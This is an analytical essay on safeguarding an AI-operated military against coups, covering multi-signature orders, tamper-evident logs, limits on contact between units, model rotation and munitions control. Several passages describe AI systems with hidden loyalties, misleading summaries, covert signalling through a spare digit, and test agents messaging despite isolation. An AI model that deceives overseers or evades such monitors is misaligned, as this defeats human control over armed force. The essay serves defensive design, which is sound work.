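Forethought offers a more speculative rule, under which fully autonomous weapons would never fire on the country's own citizens. They could operate abroad, but at home they could act only against foreign invaders or other AI systems. The country would keep a human army, which alone would handle any rebellion by citizens. An AI counterweight could still fight an AI army, but a president who wanted to disperse a crowd or arrest legislators by force would need people to do it. Forethought admits there may be dangerous edge cases. Machines would have to tell citizens from invaders, and a disloyal system would ignore the rule.

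Using both an AI service and a human unit as counterweights looks better than using either alone. An AI service from an unrelated supplier could match the main force in speed, while a human unit guards the legislature and the sites that both AI services depend on. Keeping an existing human unit while the rest of the army automates would be safer than abolishing it and creating a new guard later, since De Bruin found that the risk of a coup rises in the year after rulers create new forces.

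## Separate chains of command

Two AI services from unrelated suppliers offer little protection against a president whom both obey. A government that divides its forces also has to divide the authority to command them. Some rulers required political officers to sign orders alongside the commander. Others placed security officers in units and had them report directly to the capital, or took direct control of certain commands themselves. Rulers have also restricted contact between neighbouring units and moved officers before they could build a following. Each of these methods has an equivalent for machines, though some rely on fears that a machine may not have.

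### An order in the Red Army

After the revolution of 1917, the Bolsheviks needed people who could run an army. The Revolutionary War Council of the Republic's *The Red Army on a Peace Footing* (1923) states that the revolutionaries "did not know the soldier's trade". Many of the officers who knew it had served the tsar, and they might be disloyal. The government therefore paired commanders with military commissars, political agents it trusted.

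Leon Trotsky (1918), in *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*, set out how commissars were to work alongside officers. Suppose a former tsarist officer on a Military Council, one of the bodies that issued orders to the army, wants to move a regiment to a railway junction at night. The commissar working beside him has already read the reports that prompted the plan. The officer chooses the route and the hour, because military decisions are his. The council's order is invalid until at least one commissar signs it, but by signing, the commissar vouches only that the officer had military reasons and not counter-revolutionary ones. If the commissar thinks the plan is poor, he reports his objection to the council above and lets the order go ahead. He can stop it only if he has grounds to suspect treachery. Once he signs, the order has the force of law and he must make sure the regiment obeys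 it. If he tolerates disobedience, he faces dismissal and prosecution.

The same division of labour could suit an AI-operated force. A human official may be unable to tell whether a system's battle plan is good, but he can still ask why it sends armoured vehicles to the parliament. Trotsky's commissar sat in on the planning, whereas an official who receives only the finished order has to guess its reasons.

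The army could not choose the commissars who oversaw it. The government appointed those on the Supreme Military Council, and regional appointments needed the agreement of both the local soviet's leaders and the military councils. A separate bureau coordinated the commissars' work.

Soviet leaders changed the system repeatedly. In the 1920s they let commissars in many units keep signing certain orders for the record but took away their power to hold them up. Full commissars were back by 1940, when the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940) removed them again. The Presidium's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) restored them less than four weeks after Germany invaded. Commissars now shared full responsibility for a unit's military tasks, which Trotsky had left to the commander alone. Fifteen months later the Presidium's *Abolition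 of Military Commissars* (1942) ended this, partly on the grounds that it could become "a drag" on the running of the troops.

These decrees give only the government's stated reasons for its policy, and none of them records how long a countersignature took. They also cannot show that commissars prevented a coup, because the Soviet state used secret police and purges at the same time. But in both 1940 and 1942, the leadership justified abolishing the commissars by saying it had grown more confident in the commanders. A few years of faithful service would be weak evidence of an AI model's loyalty, so dropping the second signature for machines on the same grounds would be a mistake, though a government would be tempted to do it.

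### An order in Saddam Hussein's army

Saddam Hussein required Iraqi units to get Baghdad's approval for even minor acts, strictly limited communication between them, and banned different types of troops from training together, according to the history blog Book and Sword. War on the Rocks reports that the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army*, examines how authoritarian rulers handle promotion, training, command and information, and argues that the choices that protect rulers from coups weaken their armies in battle.

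Suppose an Iraqi divisional commander in the early 1980s sees the division next to his about to give way and wants to lend it a brigade. Under these rules he cannot arrange this directly with his neighbour. He has to ask Baghdad and wait while someone there decides whether the request is a military necessity or the start of a plot, and Baghdad then has to tell both divisions. Meanwhile, a security officer in his headquarters can report on him through a channel he does not control. If the battle shifts during the wait, he has to ask again.

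Separate chains of command made it hard for Iraqi officers to organize a plot, but they did not limit Saddam Hussein's power. They also made the system depend on his office, because plotters who seized it would have held the only authority that could lawfully send loyal units against them.

The Iraqi system caused delays because a few people in Baghdad could consider only so many requests. An AI program in the presidential palace could rule on thousands of movement requests an hour, which would give a ruler Saddam Hussein's degree of control without the same delays. Governments may therefore find the Iraqi model more attractive for machines than it was for soldiers, even though it does nothing to prevent a self-coup.

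### Forethought's rule on how much one person may command

Forethought proposes the opposite, that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. It suggests two ways to arrange this.

One option is to keep the ordinary military hierarchy and give junior officers charge of small groups of autonomous weapons. A general could then command a large force only through human subordinates, any of whom might refuse. Suppose an army has 10,000 machines and a coup needs 2,000 of them. If each officer controls 50, the general has to win over 40 officers and faces the coordination game that Singh described. If each controls 1,000, he has to win over only two. Defence ministries automate partly to reduce the number of personnel they need, so they will be under pressure to make the groups larger.

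The subordinates also have to be technically necessary. If the general can command the machines directly from his console, even through a feature meant only for emergencies, he doesn't need the officers in between.

Forethought's alternative is to let a large group of weapons act as one force but require several people to approve any orders given to it. Bigger changes in strategic objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. This allows faster coordination than the first arrangement, but it relies on a handful of people instead of dozens. A government could combine the two by using the hierarchy for ordinary operations and joint approval for any large movement inside the country.

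Forethought does not say how much force is "enough". The limit should depend on what one person could bring to the capital before anyone else could respond. Forethought would also apply similar safeguards to general-purpose robots that could quickly become a military force. Otherwise an official could stay under the limit by classifying his robots as warehouse workers.

### How many signatures to require

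The nearest equivalent of a commissar's countersignature is a digital signature. Each authority holds a secret key, and a program combines the key with the text of an order to produce a code. Any machine can check the code, but only the holder of the key can produce it, and changing one word of the order makes the code invalid. A weapon can reject any order that lacks the required codes. The signed text should include the unit, place, purpose, expiry time and a serial number. Without these details, a plotter could reuse an old approval, such as one that let tanks into the capital for a parade.

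Suppose that three officials share this authority. Each has a 5% chance of backing an unlawful order, and a 90% chance of being reachable in time to approve a lawful one. If x is the chance that one official approves, and the three decide independently, the chance that at least two approve is

3x²(1 − x) + x³

and the chance that all three do is x³.

| Approvals required | Unlawful order passes | Lawful order passes |
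|---|---|---|
| One named official | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three | 0.01% | 73% |

Requiring approval from two of three officials lets fewer unlawful orders through, and blocks fewer lawful ones, than relying on a single official. Requiring all three to approve makes an unlawful order much less likely to pass, but it also blocks more than a quarter of lawful orders, including orders to defend the government.

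These results depend heavily on the assumption that the officials act independently. Suppose that one percentage point of each official's 5% comes from something that would sway all three at once, such as membership of the same faction. The risk when two of the three must sign then roughly doubles, to 1.5%, and the risk when all three must sign rises about eightyfold, to 1%. Requiring the third signature is then a poor trade-off, because it removes only a third of the remaining risk and still blocks 27% of lawful orders.

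The power to appoint the officials matters even more. If a president can replace one of the three with an ally, he needs to win over only one of the other two under a two-of-three rule. His chance of doing so is almost 10%, twice the risk from relying on a single independent official. A safer trio would hold office on different terms and be unable to dismiss one another, such as a minister, an officer of the legislature and a judge. Their keys should also be held by different people, since an administrator who stores all three can sign for everyone.

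Adding officials to improve availability can make it easier to get an unlawful order approved. If any two of ten may approve, the chance that at least two would back such an order is 8.6%. Approaching ten people also raises a plotter's risk of exposure, but only if they talk. The rules should therefore require an official who refuses an order to report the request.

### Delay, habit and AI summaries

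Joint approval takes time that a unit under attack may not have. Suppose each of three officials takes ten minutes on average to answer, and response times follow an exponential distribution, a common model of random waiting. The second answer then arrives after about 8 minutes on average, and the third after about 18. Either delay is acceptable for sending a brigade into a city but too long to stop an incoming missile. Officials can instead approve a mission in advance, with limits on its area, duration and targets, and leave the machines free to fight within those limits. The limits have to be narrow, because an approved order to "secure the capital" would cover most of what a plotter wants to do.

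The army also needs a rule for what a unit does when it loses contact with the approvers. If the unit must stop, an enemy can paralyse the army by jamming its radios, but if it may act on a single officer's orders, a plotter has a reason to jam them himself. A reasonable compromise would let the unit continue its approved mission where it is, but not start a new one or, above all, move towards the seat of government.

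Habit could weaken the system more than disloyalty does. An official who approves thousands of lawful orders without ever seeing an unlawful one will be tempted to stop reading them. If each official signs one order in ten unread, his chance of passing an unlawful order rises from 5% to 14.5%. The chance that two of three pass it rises from 0.7% to 5.7%, slightly higher than the 5% chance for a single official who reads everything. A government could test its officials by slipping fake unlawful orders into the queue and cancelling them before they reach a weapon. It should also ask for fewer signatures. Officials are more likely to read the orders if they see only those that move forces near the capital, allow the use of weapons at home or change who may command.

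The officials who approve an order may be reading an AI system's summary of it, however. Forethought warns that systems with secret loyalties could give their sponsor's opponents misleading advice. If three officials rely on the same model, and it describes a column heading for the capital as an exercise, their signatures reflect only the model's judgement. Each official could use a system from a different supplier, but they should also see the order itself, a map of where it sends the units, and the name of the person who asked for it. They should also be able to telephone someone at the scene. These checks take time, which is another reason to reserve them for the few orders that could matter in a coup.

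### Reports that bypass the command

A second chain of command can carry information up as well as orders down, as it did for the security agencies Quinlivan describes. In an AI-operated military, the equivalent is a record of what each unit did, sent to a body the unit's commander cannot control.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, give the most detailed list of what such a record might hold. They start with the measures used to stop companies from fixing prices or rigging bids: penalties, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market rules and good governance. Then they look for a counterpart to each in groups of AI systems. For monitoring, they propose logging the messages between systems with their times and routes, each system's actions, and whatever it reads from or writes to memory. They also want the people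 who run the systems kept separate from those who oversee them. For instance, a team that trains a system to perform well should not also set the threshold at which its behaviour counts as suspicious.

In an army, the equivalent would be to stop the general staff from deciding which of its own movements trigger an alarm. Forethought proposes sharing information about how AI is used in high-stakes settings such as the military with several trusted recipients, including legislators from all the major political parties. It also proposes that AI systems alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. Such alerts could work well against a plotting general if the AI systems are trustworthy, but they would not help against a disloyal system, which could stay silent or accuse a loyal commander.

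The log should therefore come from a recorder that the model cannot alter. If each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, inspectors holding copies of earlier codes can tell when somebody has deleted or rewritten an entry. A unit that stops reporting should also trigger an inquiry, although in wartime the cause will often be jamming or damage. Live reports would help an enemy who intercepted them, so reports from the front could be delayed by some hours. Units near the capital would still have to report immediately, because a coup there could be over before a delayed report arrived.

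A log can frighten a human commander, who knows that people he did not choose will see every order he gives, though it is unlikely to frighten a machine the way informers frightened Iraqi officers.

The volume of reports is a serious obstacle. Idowu and colleagues point out that people cannot review millions of interactions a day, and that fully automated oversight may develop blind spots that the monitored systems learn to exploit. If 10,000 units each produce 100 reports a day, and a reviewer reads one a minute for eight hours, the army needs more than 2,000 reviewers, so software has to do most of the sorting. Idowu and colleagues suggest a graduated response, in which a weak signal brings closer scrutiny, a stronger one brings an audit and restricted communication, and only strong evidence brings a penalty. They would also audit at random, so that systems cannot limit their good behavior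 to times when they expect an audit.

They also warn that reviewers may mistake correlated behaviour for coordination, because systems with similar training will often act alike for innocent reasons. Two units that turn towards the capital at the same moment may be conspiring, or may have received the same false report of an attack. A reviewer may have to halt them before knowing which.

### Limiting contact between units

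Saddam Hussein restricted communication among his officers to keep them from conspiring. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI systems. Designers can limit messages to what a task requires and filter free text. They can give each system a different, partly overlapping view of events, so that it cannot easily check whether the others are keeping to a secret plan. They can also delay or combine the information that systems receive about one another, or change the identities under which they interact.

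For an army, this might mean that neighbouring units exchange only positions, targets and warnings, in a fixed format. This makes a coup hard to plan, since planning takes many messages, but it cannot prevent a unit from sending a brief signal. If a unit reports its position as a string of digits and nobody checks the last one, it can use that digit to send one of ten messages, one of which could mean "now". Idowu and colleagues also note that systems may coordinate through the timing or order of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated, which is another reason to doubt that a ban on contact will hold.

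Limiting contact between copies of one model does little to prevent coordination, because the copies tend to make similar decisions without communicating. It also creates a problem that Iraqi officers would have recognised, since units that know little about their neighbours cannot support them well and may fire on them by mistake. Loosening the limits at the border, while tightening them around the capital, would reduce this problem where fighting is most likely.

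The restrictions should never prevent a system from communicating with its overseers. Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication can stop a system from reporting collusion it has taken part in and can scatter the evidence that monitors need.

### Rotating models and overseers

Rulers rotate officers so that no colonel commands the same soldiers long enough for them to follow him against the government. Public agencies rotate inspectors because people who deal with an industry for years begin to share its outlook. Idowu and colleagues apply both ideas to AI. They propose periodically changing a system's version, partners and tasks, and replacing the overseers so that they do not become tuned to a few known patterns of misconduct.

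Rotation can be useful for AI systems even though software has no close counterpart to soldiers' personal attachment to a commander. Systems that work together for months may develop shared habits or store useful information in memory. Moving them to new partners and clearing their memory would disrupt both. The human officers who command the machines should also rotate, as officers traditionally have, because they may learn which colleagues would ignore a coup plot.

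Rotation does not help against a planted loyalty, because the model keeps that loyalty wherever it is posted, and it can make matters worse. Suppose an army has three models, one of them disloyal, and the disloyal one can strike only while it guards the capital. If the army picks one model at random to guard the capital permanently, the chance that it picks the disloyal one is one in three. If it picks a model at random every month, the chance that the disloyal one gets at least one turn within ten months is 98%. Rotation makes sense when a conspiracy needs a long time in one place to form, but fixed assignment is better when a single opportunity is enough. A designer should probably assign the model that auditors understand best to the posts nearest the government and leave it there.

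When a defence ministry replaces a suspect model, it also has to decide whether the replacement counts as a different model. Idowu and colleagues describe how a developer might respond to a penalty on "Model A" by releasing "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed and a clean reputation. The ministry should treat such a variant as the same model until an audit shows otherwise.

### A force that does not wait for approval

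Approval rules stop a general or president from sending unlawful orders to an obedient force. They also make the force harder to hack, because a hacker has to steal two keys instead of one. But a force with misaligned aims or a hidden loyalty can ignore the rules unless it physically cannot move without approval.

A Soviet commissar's refusal to sign an order mattered because each soldier in effect checked for the signature himself and might not follow an order without it. The commissar could also call on the rest of the Soviet state against a commander who went ahead anyway. In an AI-operated force, the check is software. If it runs inside the model it is meant to restrain, or on a computer that the model can reprogram, a disloyal model can skip it.

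The signature verifier therefore has to sit between the model and the engines or weapons, on hardware that the model cannot change. It can be far simpler than the model because it only has to compare codes, times and places. Engineers could inspect a program that small line by line, which nobody can do with a large neural network. A different supplier should build the verifier, and the officials who hold the signing keys should not be able to replace it on their own.

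## Control of munitions and firing authority

A verifier that checks signatures before a weapon fires is electronic, and someone may find a way to bypass it. Even then, the weapon can't fire if it holds no ammunition.

Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, follows the political scientist Peter Feaver in separating measures that change soldiers' disposition to act against the government from those that reduce their ability to do so. Munitions control reduces ability, so of the four techniques it depends least on the armed unit's disposition. The government must instead rely on the loyalty of the few people who can release the munitions, rather than that of thousands of armed units.

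### Armies without ammunition

Muammar Gaddafi banned live-fire exercises in Libya's regular army. Powell, drawing on the military analyst Kenneth Pollack, adds that in the 1980s Gaddafi also moved and purged commanders without warning and forbade the army to form division-level commands. A ban on live fire makes soldiers shoot badly, but it also leaves units with little reason to draw ammunition in peacetime, so any unit that does attracts attention. Machines can practise in simulation, so a ban would do little to harm their aim, but an unexplained request for ammunition would still be a warning sign.

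Gaddafi kept only some of his forces short of arms. KUNC's *Gadhafi's Military Muscle Concentrated in Elite Units* (2011) reports that his four elite brigades had about 10,000 men in total, while the regular army stayed relatively weak. His son Khamis commanded the strongest brigade, the 32nd Armoured, which had 4,000 to 5,000 men and Russian-made tanks.

Siaka Stevens followed a similar course in Sierra Leone. According to Powell, his government let the army's training decline, gave special attention to a paramilitary Internal Security Unit, and eventually disarmed the army.

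The early United States went further, keeping its weapons but sending nearly all its soldiers home. Within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, the government had cut the Continental Army to 700 men. It soon reduced them to 80 privates, with 25 guarding the stores at Fort Pitt and 55 guarding those at West Point, and no officer above the rank of captain.

Most governments that want a working army choose something milder, such as a rule that vehicles stay unloaded in barracks. The Miami Herald reported that Venezuelan counter-intelligence officers at Fort Tiuna in Caracas found one battalion's armoured vehicles loaded with ammunition, in violation of regulations. They arrested the commander, and prosecutors charged him and five lieutenant colonels with treason. The charges are the government's account and do not prove a plot, but the case shows how munitions control can work without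 a physical barrier. If vehicles are normally kept unloaded, an inspector can detect a breach by opening a hatch, which is much easier than judging whether an officer or an AI system is loyal.

Distance can also protect a government from its own forces. Saudi Arabia kept its regular army near the borders, which gave the National Guard time to respond if the army marched on the capital. Distance can hinder small drones more than it hindered soldiers. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour on a half-hour battery cannot reach a city 60 kilometres away unless it is carried or recharged on the way. However, some one-way attack drones can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, so stationing them at the border achieves little.

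### What the studies leave out

Nobody appears to have measured how much any of this lowers the risk of a coup. Powell tests several kinds of coup-proofing on data from 151 states between 1962 and 2008. His measures cover the size and number of rival forces, spending per soldier, armoured vehicles per soldier, and purges, but not ammunition, fuel or distance from the capital.

The historical cases do not show how much undersupplying an army protects a ruler, because the rulers who did this also built up guard forces. In May 1984, Gaddafi's Jamahiriyyah Guard defeated a coup attempt by the army. The army's poor preparation may have contributed to the defeat, but so may the guard's strength, and one case is not enough to separate the two effects.

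Empty depots would not prove that a government was withholding ammunition to prevent a coup either, since an army can also run short because someone stole the money. Powell cites research on African armies that were chronically short of ammunition, fuel and spare parts because most of the military budget went on officers' salaries and allowances. One West African country spent only 5% on operations, maintenance and training.

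Some evidence points the other way. *Increased army mechanization reduces the risk of a coup d'état* reports that states with more tanks and armoured vehicles per soldier face a lower risk of coups. Well-equipped soldiers may be more content, as Powell's theory predicts. But governments may also buy tanks mainly for armies they already trust, in which case the tanks do not cause the lower risk. In March 2012, soldiers in Mali overthrew the government after complaining that it gave them too little to fight the Tuareg insurgency in the north. Officers who have to fight a war with unarmed drones may be similarly resentful, though the drones themselves are unlikely to be.

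### Locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have worked harder to keep their own forces from firing nuclear weapons than any other kind. Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), describes the "always/never dilemma" facing the designers of these controls. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise. A lock that stops a rogue colonel from firing also stops a loyal one whose code has not arrived, and removing it would let both fire.

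American nuclear policy at first put preventing unauthorised use ahead of being ready to fire. A 1946 law gave the bombs to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which at first kept the nuclear cores while the air force kept the aircraft. An officer who wanted to drop a bomb without orders would have needed accomplices in the commission. Fear of a surprise attack ended this separation. During the 1950s, presidents moved much of the stockpile to the armed forces, and engineers introduced sealed weapons whose cores stayed inside. Analysts believe that Pakistan still stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime.

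Coded locks partly replaced separate custody. In late 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are coded switches inside a weapon that block a step needed to arm it. A higher headquarters holds the code and sends it only when it authorises use. Later versions shut down after several wrong guesses. A thief who gets ten guesses at a six-digit code, for example, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening the lock. Engineers also placed the switch deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not easily wire around it.

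Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each of the two people present must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In American missile launch centres, two officers turn keys at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A drone depot could copy this rule by requiring two armourers from different services to be present whenever ammunition leaves the store. This would complement the joint approval of orders, which does not prevent a lone armourer from loading drones without approval.

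Forces that may have to fire at short notice have tended to put the ability to fire ahead of safeguards against unauthorised use. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the US air force for years set the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force denies this. Britain does not require a code from shore to fire the missiles on its submarines, because an attack on London might leave nobody to send one.

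An army could fit drones with the kind of coded locks used on nuclear weapons, but it would be harder to reproduce the conditions in which those locks worked. Nuclear weapons spend decades in storage, so officers do not get used to handing out the codes, whereas an army would release drones every day for patrols and training. Explosive charges for drones can be made in a small workshop, while plutonium is scarce. Nuclear weapons are also of little use for arresting a president, so the absence of coups using stolen warheads is weak evidence that coded locks would stop a coup carried out with other weapons.

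### Six things to withhold from a machine

An AI-operated unit needs more supplies than a rifleman does, which gives a government more things to withhold. For each one, a designer has to know who holds it, whether the unit can get it elsewhere, and whether the unit can still fight if the control breaks down. A control fails armed if the unit can still fight and fails disarmed if it can't.

| Control | Possible holder | Ways around it | If it breaks down |
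|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | Depot staff outside the unit's command | Raiding a depot, hoarding training rounds | Disarmed before issue, armed after |
| Charging and fuel | Base operators | Civilian sockets, filling stations, solar panels | Disarmed, after minutes or days |
| Firing codes | Officials outside the command | Stealing codes, rewiring the lock | Depends on whether firing or stopping needs the code |
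| Data links | Network operators | Commercial satellites, mobile networks, unit-to-unit radio | Depends on the rule for lost contact |
| Computing | Data centre operators | Running the model on board | Disarmed if remote, no effect if on board |
| Repair | Workshops and suppliers | Stripping other machines for parts | Disarmed, after weeks |

Controlling ammunition is the most dependable of these methods, because a hacker cannot deliver shells over a network and inspectors can count what is in the store. Once ammunition has been issued, depot staff can withhold further loads but cannot recover what the troops already have. Some drones are munitions that crash into their targets, so an army would have to store their explosive charges separately, as the United States once did with the cores of its nuclear bombs.

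Whoever controls charging has repeated chances to refuse it. If a small drone flies for half an hour and then charges for an hour, only a third of the force can be in the air at any time, so a plotter who wants 10,000 drones aloft needs 30,000. If the chargers are shut off, all the drones will be on the ground within half an hour. But drones that can perch on rooftops and watch from there would last much longer, and a ground vehicle with a full tank can drive several hundred kilometres, which is enough for most coups. Plotters could also charge drones using the electricity supply in any building.

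A government can control a weapon with a kill switch, which stops it by sending a code, or with a release code, which the weapon must receive before it can fire. A plotter can defeat a kill switch by jamming the signal, but jamming a release code leaves the weapon disarmed. The release should also expire. If it lasts six hours, drones that turn against the government can keep firing for at most six hours, even if nobody can reach them. A loyal unit jammed by the enemy would also lose the ability to fire, so an army might issue longer releases at the border than in the capital. The lock that enforces the release should be on the same kind of separate hardware as the signature verifier.

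Cutting the data links is a weaker control than it looks, because armies expect jamming in wartime and want weapons that can keep fighting when jammed. Cutting the links will stop a general's unlawful order that has not yet been sent, but once the weapons have received the order, it may only prevent a recall.

Control over computing depends on where the model runs. Operators can switch off a model that is too large to fit on a drone and runs in a data centre, but not one that runs on board. A government can also store its drones with no model installed and issue the weights only when it needs the drones, much as the early United States kept its weapons and dismissed its soldiers. But controlling weights is a poor substitute for controlling ammunition, because a shell can be fired only once, while a single leaked copy of the weights could be installed on every stored drone in the country.

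Withholding repairs is too slow to stop a coup that lasts a day, though it could weaken a junta over the following months. Whoever supplies the parts could weaken a lawful government in the same way.

### Arming 50,000 drones

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's report, guessed that a coup might take "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones". He had in mind a private force that seizes key places and intimidates key people without defeating the whole army. He also assumed the plotters' AI was very good at political strategy, including building alliances and making the force look stronger than it was. He gave no calculation for the number, so it is useful only as a starting point.

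Suppose an army has 50,000 drones and keeps 5% of them, or 2,500, armed. Five depots can each arm 500 drones an hour, so arming the other 47,500 would take 19 hours. But if a plotter controls all five depots and every drone obeys him, he needs to arm only 7,500 more to reach Davidson's figure of 10,000, which would take three hours.

In general, the delay in hours is

(T − A)/(k × r)

where T is the number of drones a coup needs, A the number already armed, k the number of depots the plotter controls, and r the number of drones each depot can arm in an hour. The table gives the delay if he controls all five depots, followed by the delay if he controls only one.

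| Armed at the start | Coup needs 5,000 | Coup needs 10,000 | Coup needs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | 1.8 or 9 hours | 3.8 or 19 hours | 7.8 or 39 hours |
| 2,500 (5%) | 1 or 5 hours | 3 or 15 hours | 7 or 35 hours |
| 5,000 (10%) | none | 2 or 10 hours | 6 or 30 hours |
| 10,000 (20%) | none | none | 4 or 20 hours |

If the plotter controls all five depots and needs 10,000 drones, cutting the share of drones kept armed from 5% to 1% gains the government only 48 minutes. Keeping him from controlling four of the depots gains it twelve hours. Separating custody of the depots therefore deserves more effort than keeping the armed share very low.

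Limiting what each depot holds could help even more. If every depot keeps only 1,000 loads and the main stocks are elsewhere, a plotter who seizes all five depots can arm 5,000 more drones. That gives him 7,500 armed drones, still fewer than 10,000, however fast he loads them.

The three-hour delay is useful only if somebody responds before it ends. Suppose a loyal unit needs two hours to reach the depots. It will arrive in time if the alarm comes half an hour after loading starts, but not if the alarm comes after ninety minutes. Depots should therefore report every issue of ammunition as it happens to people outside the army's command.

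The coup threshold could also be far below any in the table. Niger's presidential guard blockaded the president in 2023 with 350 men, and the 2,500 drones already armed are about seven times that number. If a few hundred drones are enough, controlling the depots does little to prevent a coup, and the government has to limit the number of armed drones within reach of the capital. In this example, it might allow no more than 100.

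The same delay would help an invader. With six hours' warning, the five depots could arm 15,000 drones, and the army would meet the attack with 17,500 of its 50,000 drones armed.

### How plotters get around an empty magazine

Automated depots would shorten all these times. If robots can load 5,000 drones an hour at each depot, a plotter with five depots reaches 10,000 in 18 minutes. The robots also replace the armourers who might have refused to load or alerted someone. If the robots run the same model as the drones, a hidden loyalty in that model would affect both, and the depots would arm the drones for the coup. Loading is a small job compared with fighting, so an army that automates most of its front line could still leave loading to people.

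A plotter may also make his own weapons. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson describes factories that appear to build industrial robots while secretly producing small military drones, with no workers to notice. He also describes a company that openly builds enough automated industry to switch to weapons within a few months. Forethought warns that AI could develop weapons without human workers who might expose the project. A government that counts only the munitions in its own depots would miss this. It would also have to inspect civilian factories and track the supply of explosives, which are harder to disguise as robot parts.

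Thieves can target the codes or the ammunition store. Davidson thinks that an organisation with a large lead in hacking could break into several military systems even if each had different defences. A stolen code would open every lock that uses it, so each drone should have its own, and no single computer should hold the full list. Stealing ammunition requires people or machines at the site. RANE's *Will Venezuela's Military Turn on the President* (2017) describes a dawn raid on Fort Paramacay in Valencia, in which intruders reached the armoury and, by the government's account, took more than 90 rifles and four rocket-propelled grenades. Security forces killed two of them. RANE notes that the first reports all came from the government and that for some hours it was unclear whether the raid was a stunt, but concludes that a theft did occur. Stealing the thousands of loads in the example would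 be a much larger operation, requiring trucks and several hours.

Machines can do harm without ammunition. A 10-kilogram drone flying at 30 metres a second carries 4,500 joules of kinetic energy, about twice as much as a bullet from the type of rifle stolen at Fort Paramacay. Unarmed vehicles can block roads and ram gates, and unarmed drones can find and follow legislators.

Coup plotters can also bluff with unloaded drones. The 10,000 drones in Davidson's scenario would succeed partly by intimidation, and people on the ground cannot tell whether a drone is loaded. If officers join the side they expect to win, as Singh argues, a capital full of unloaded drones might convince them that the coup has already succeeded. Loyal commanders and legislators could counter the bluff if they can check munitions depot records during the crisis and announce that the drones have no ammunition.

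War suspends the safeguard, because an army has to issue its ammunition to fight. A plotter can wait for a war or try to fake one. Davidson mentions that a leader could stage a foreign attack to justify emergency powers, and the same ploy would work equally well to open the depots. A government can limit the danger by deciding in advance that a war at the border releases ammunition only there, while depots near the capital stay under peacetime rules unless the fighting gets close. It also needs a plan to collect unused ammunition afterwards, when soldiers will have become used to keeping it.

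The people who hold the keys to weapons may be part of the plot. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters cut Gorbachev's communications at his holiday home, including the link for the briefcase through which he could authorise a nuclear launch. The defence minister, who was one of the plotters, had a briefcase of his own. In 1971, Morocco's King Hassan II survived a coup attempt led by General Mohamed Medbouh, the head of his military cabinet. Hassan then made Mohamed Oufkir defence minister, and Oufkir took part in a second attempt the following year. Vetting the key-holders and splitting the keys between them both reduce this risk, unless they all answer to someone who joins the plot. Gaddafi and Stevens decided which of their own forces had weapons, so their controls could not protect anyone from the two leaders themselves.

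Plotters can also trick honest key-holders into releasing ammunition. According to the official version, reported in Africa Confidential, Medbouh's side brought 1,400 cadets to the king's palace at Skhirate under a pretext. The cadets left their school at Ahermoumou in a convoy of trucks, believing that they were going on manoeuvres with live ammunition near Casablanca. They were first told that a coup was under way, and that they had to save the king, when they reached the road in front of the palace. The government had reason to present the cadets as dupes, but the pretext is plausible because it explained both the ammunition and the journey. The same story could deceive a depot officer or a machine that checks orders. A government can make it much harder to use by banning live ammunition from every exercise within reach of the capital, so that any request for live ammunition for such an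 exercise is grounds to refuse and raise the alarm.

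## Costs, combination and testing

Locked depots and orders that need two signatures slow down a plotter, but they also slow down an army responding to an invasion. Human armies have suffered defeats because of coup-proofing. An AI-operated force would avoid the problems that arise from soldiers' morale and officers' careers, but it would still have to maintain duplicate forces, wait for orders to be approved and leave units without ammunition.

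### What coup-proofing costs human armies

The main statistical evidence comes from *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011). According to Sudduth, Pilster and Böhmelt found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost in battle for each defender it killed. Their explanation is that coup-proofing weakens leadership and initiative and makes it harder for units to work together.

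Their result mostly concerns counterbalancing, because they measured coup-proofing by how far a country divides its ground forces. It does not show how a second signature or a locked magazine affects an army's performance. It also cannot prove that division causes the losses, since a regime that fears its officers may be poor or corrupt as well, and either could weaken its army.

Case studies show how coup-proofing weakens armies. Sudduth notes that frequent rotation keeps commanders from building ties with their troops, that services which never train together struggle to fight together, and that guard forces take money from the regular army. Gaddafi used all three practices, and his army performed poorly against Chad. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge supports this point by comparing North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq.

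Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, found that African states with more counterweights were significantly more likely to face civil conflict. He argues that a leader who fears a coup may put up with a rebellion, because an army strong enough to crush it could also remove him. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that counterbalancing affects how much government troops' effectiveness falls with distance from the capital. A designer should therefore estimate how much each safeguard reduces effectiveness at the border and in the capital separately.

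Leaders seem to accept less able commanders in exchange for loyalty. In laboratory experiments, participants who played leaders were more likely to choose loyal commanders, or to rotate commanders, when coups were possible. These experiments cannot show how much fighting power a real army loses from such choices.

The political scientist Dan Reiter argues that some coup-proofing measures do little harm to an army's effectiveness. This is plausible, because a ban on joint exercises stops units from training together, but paying officers well does not.

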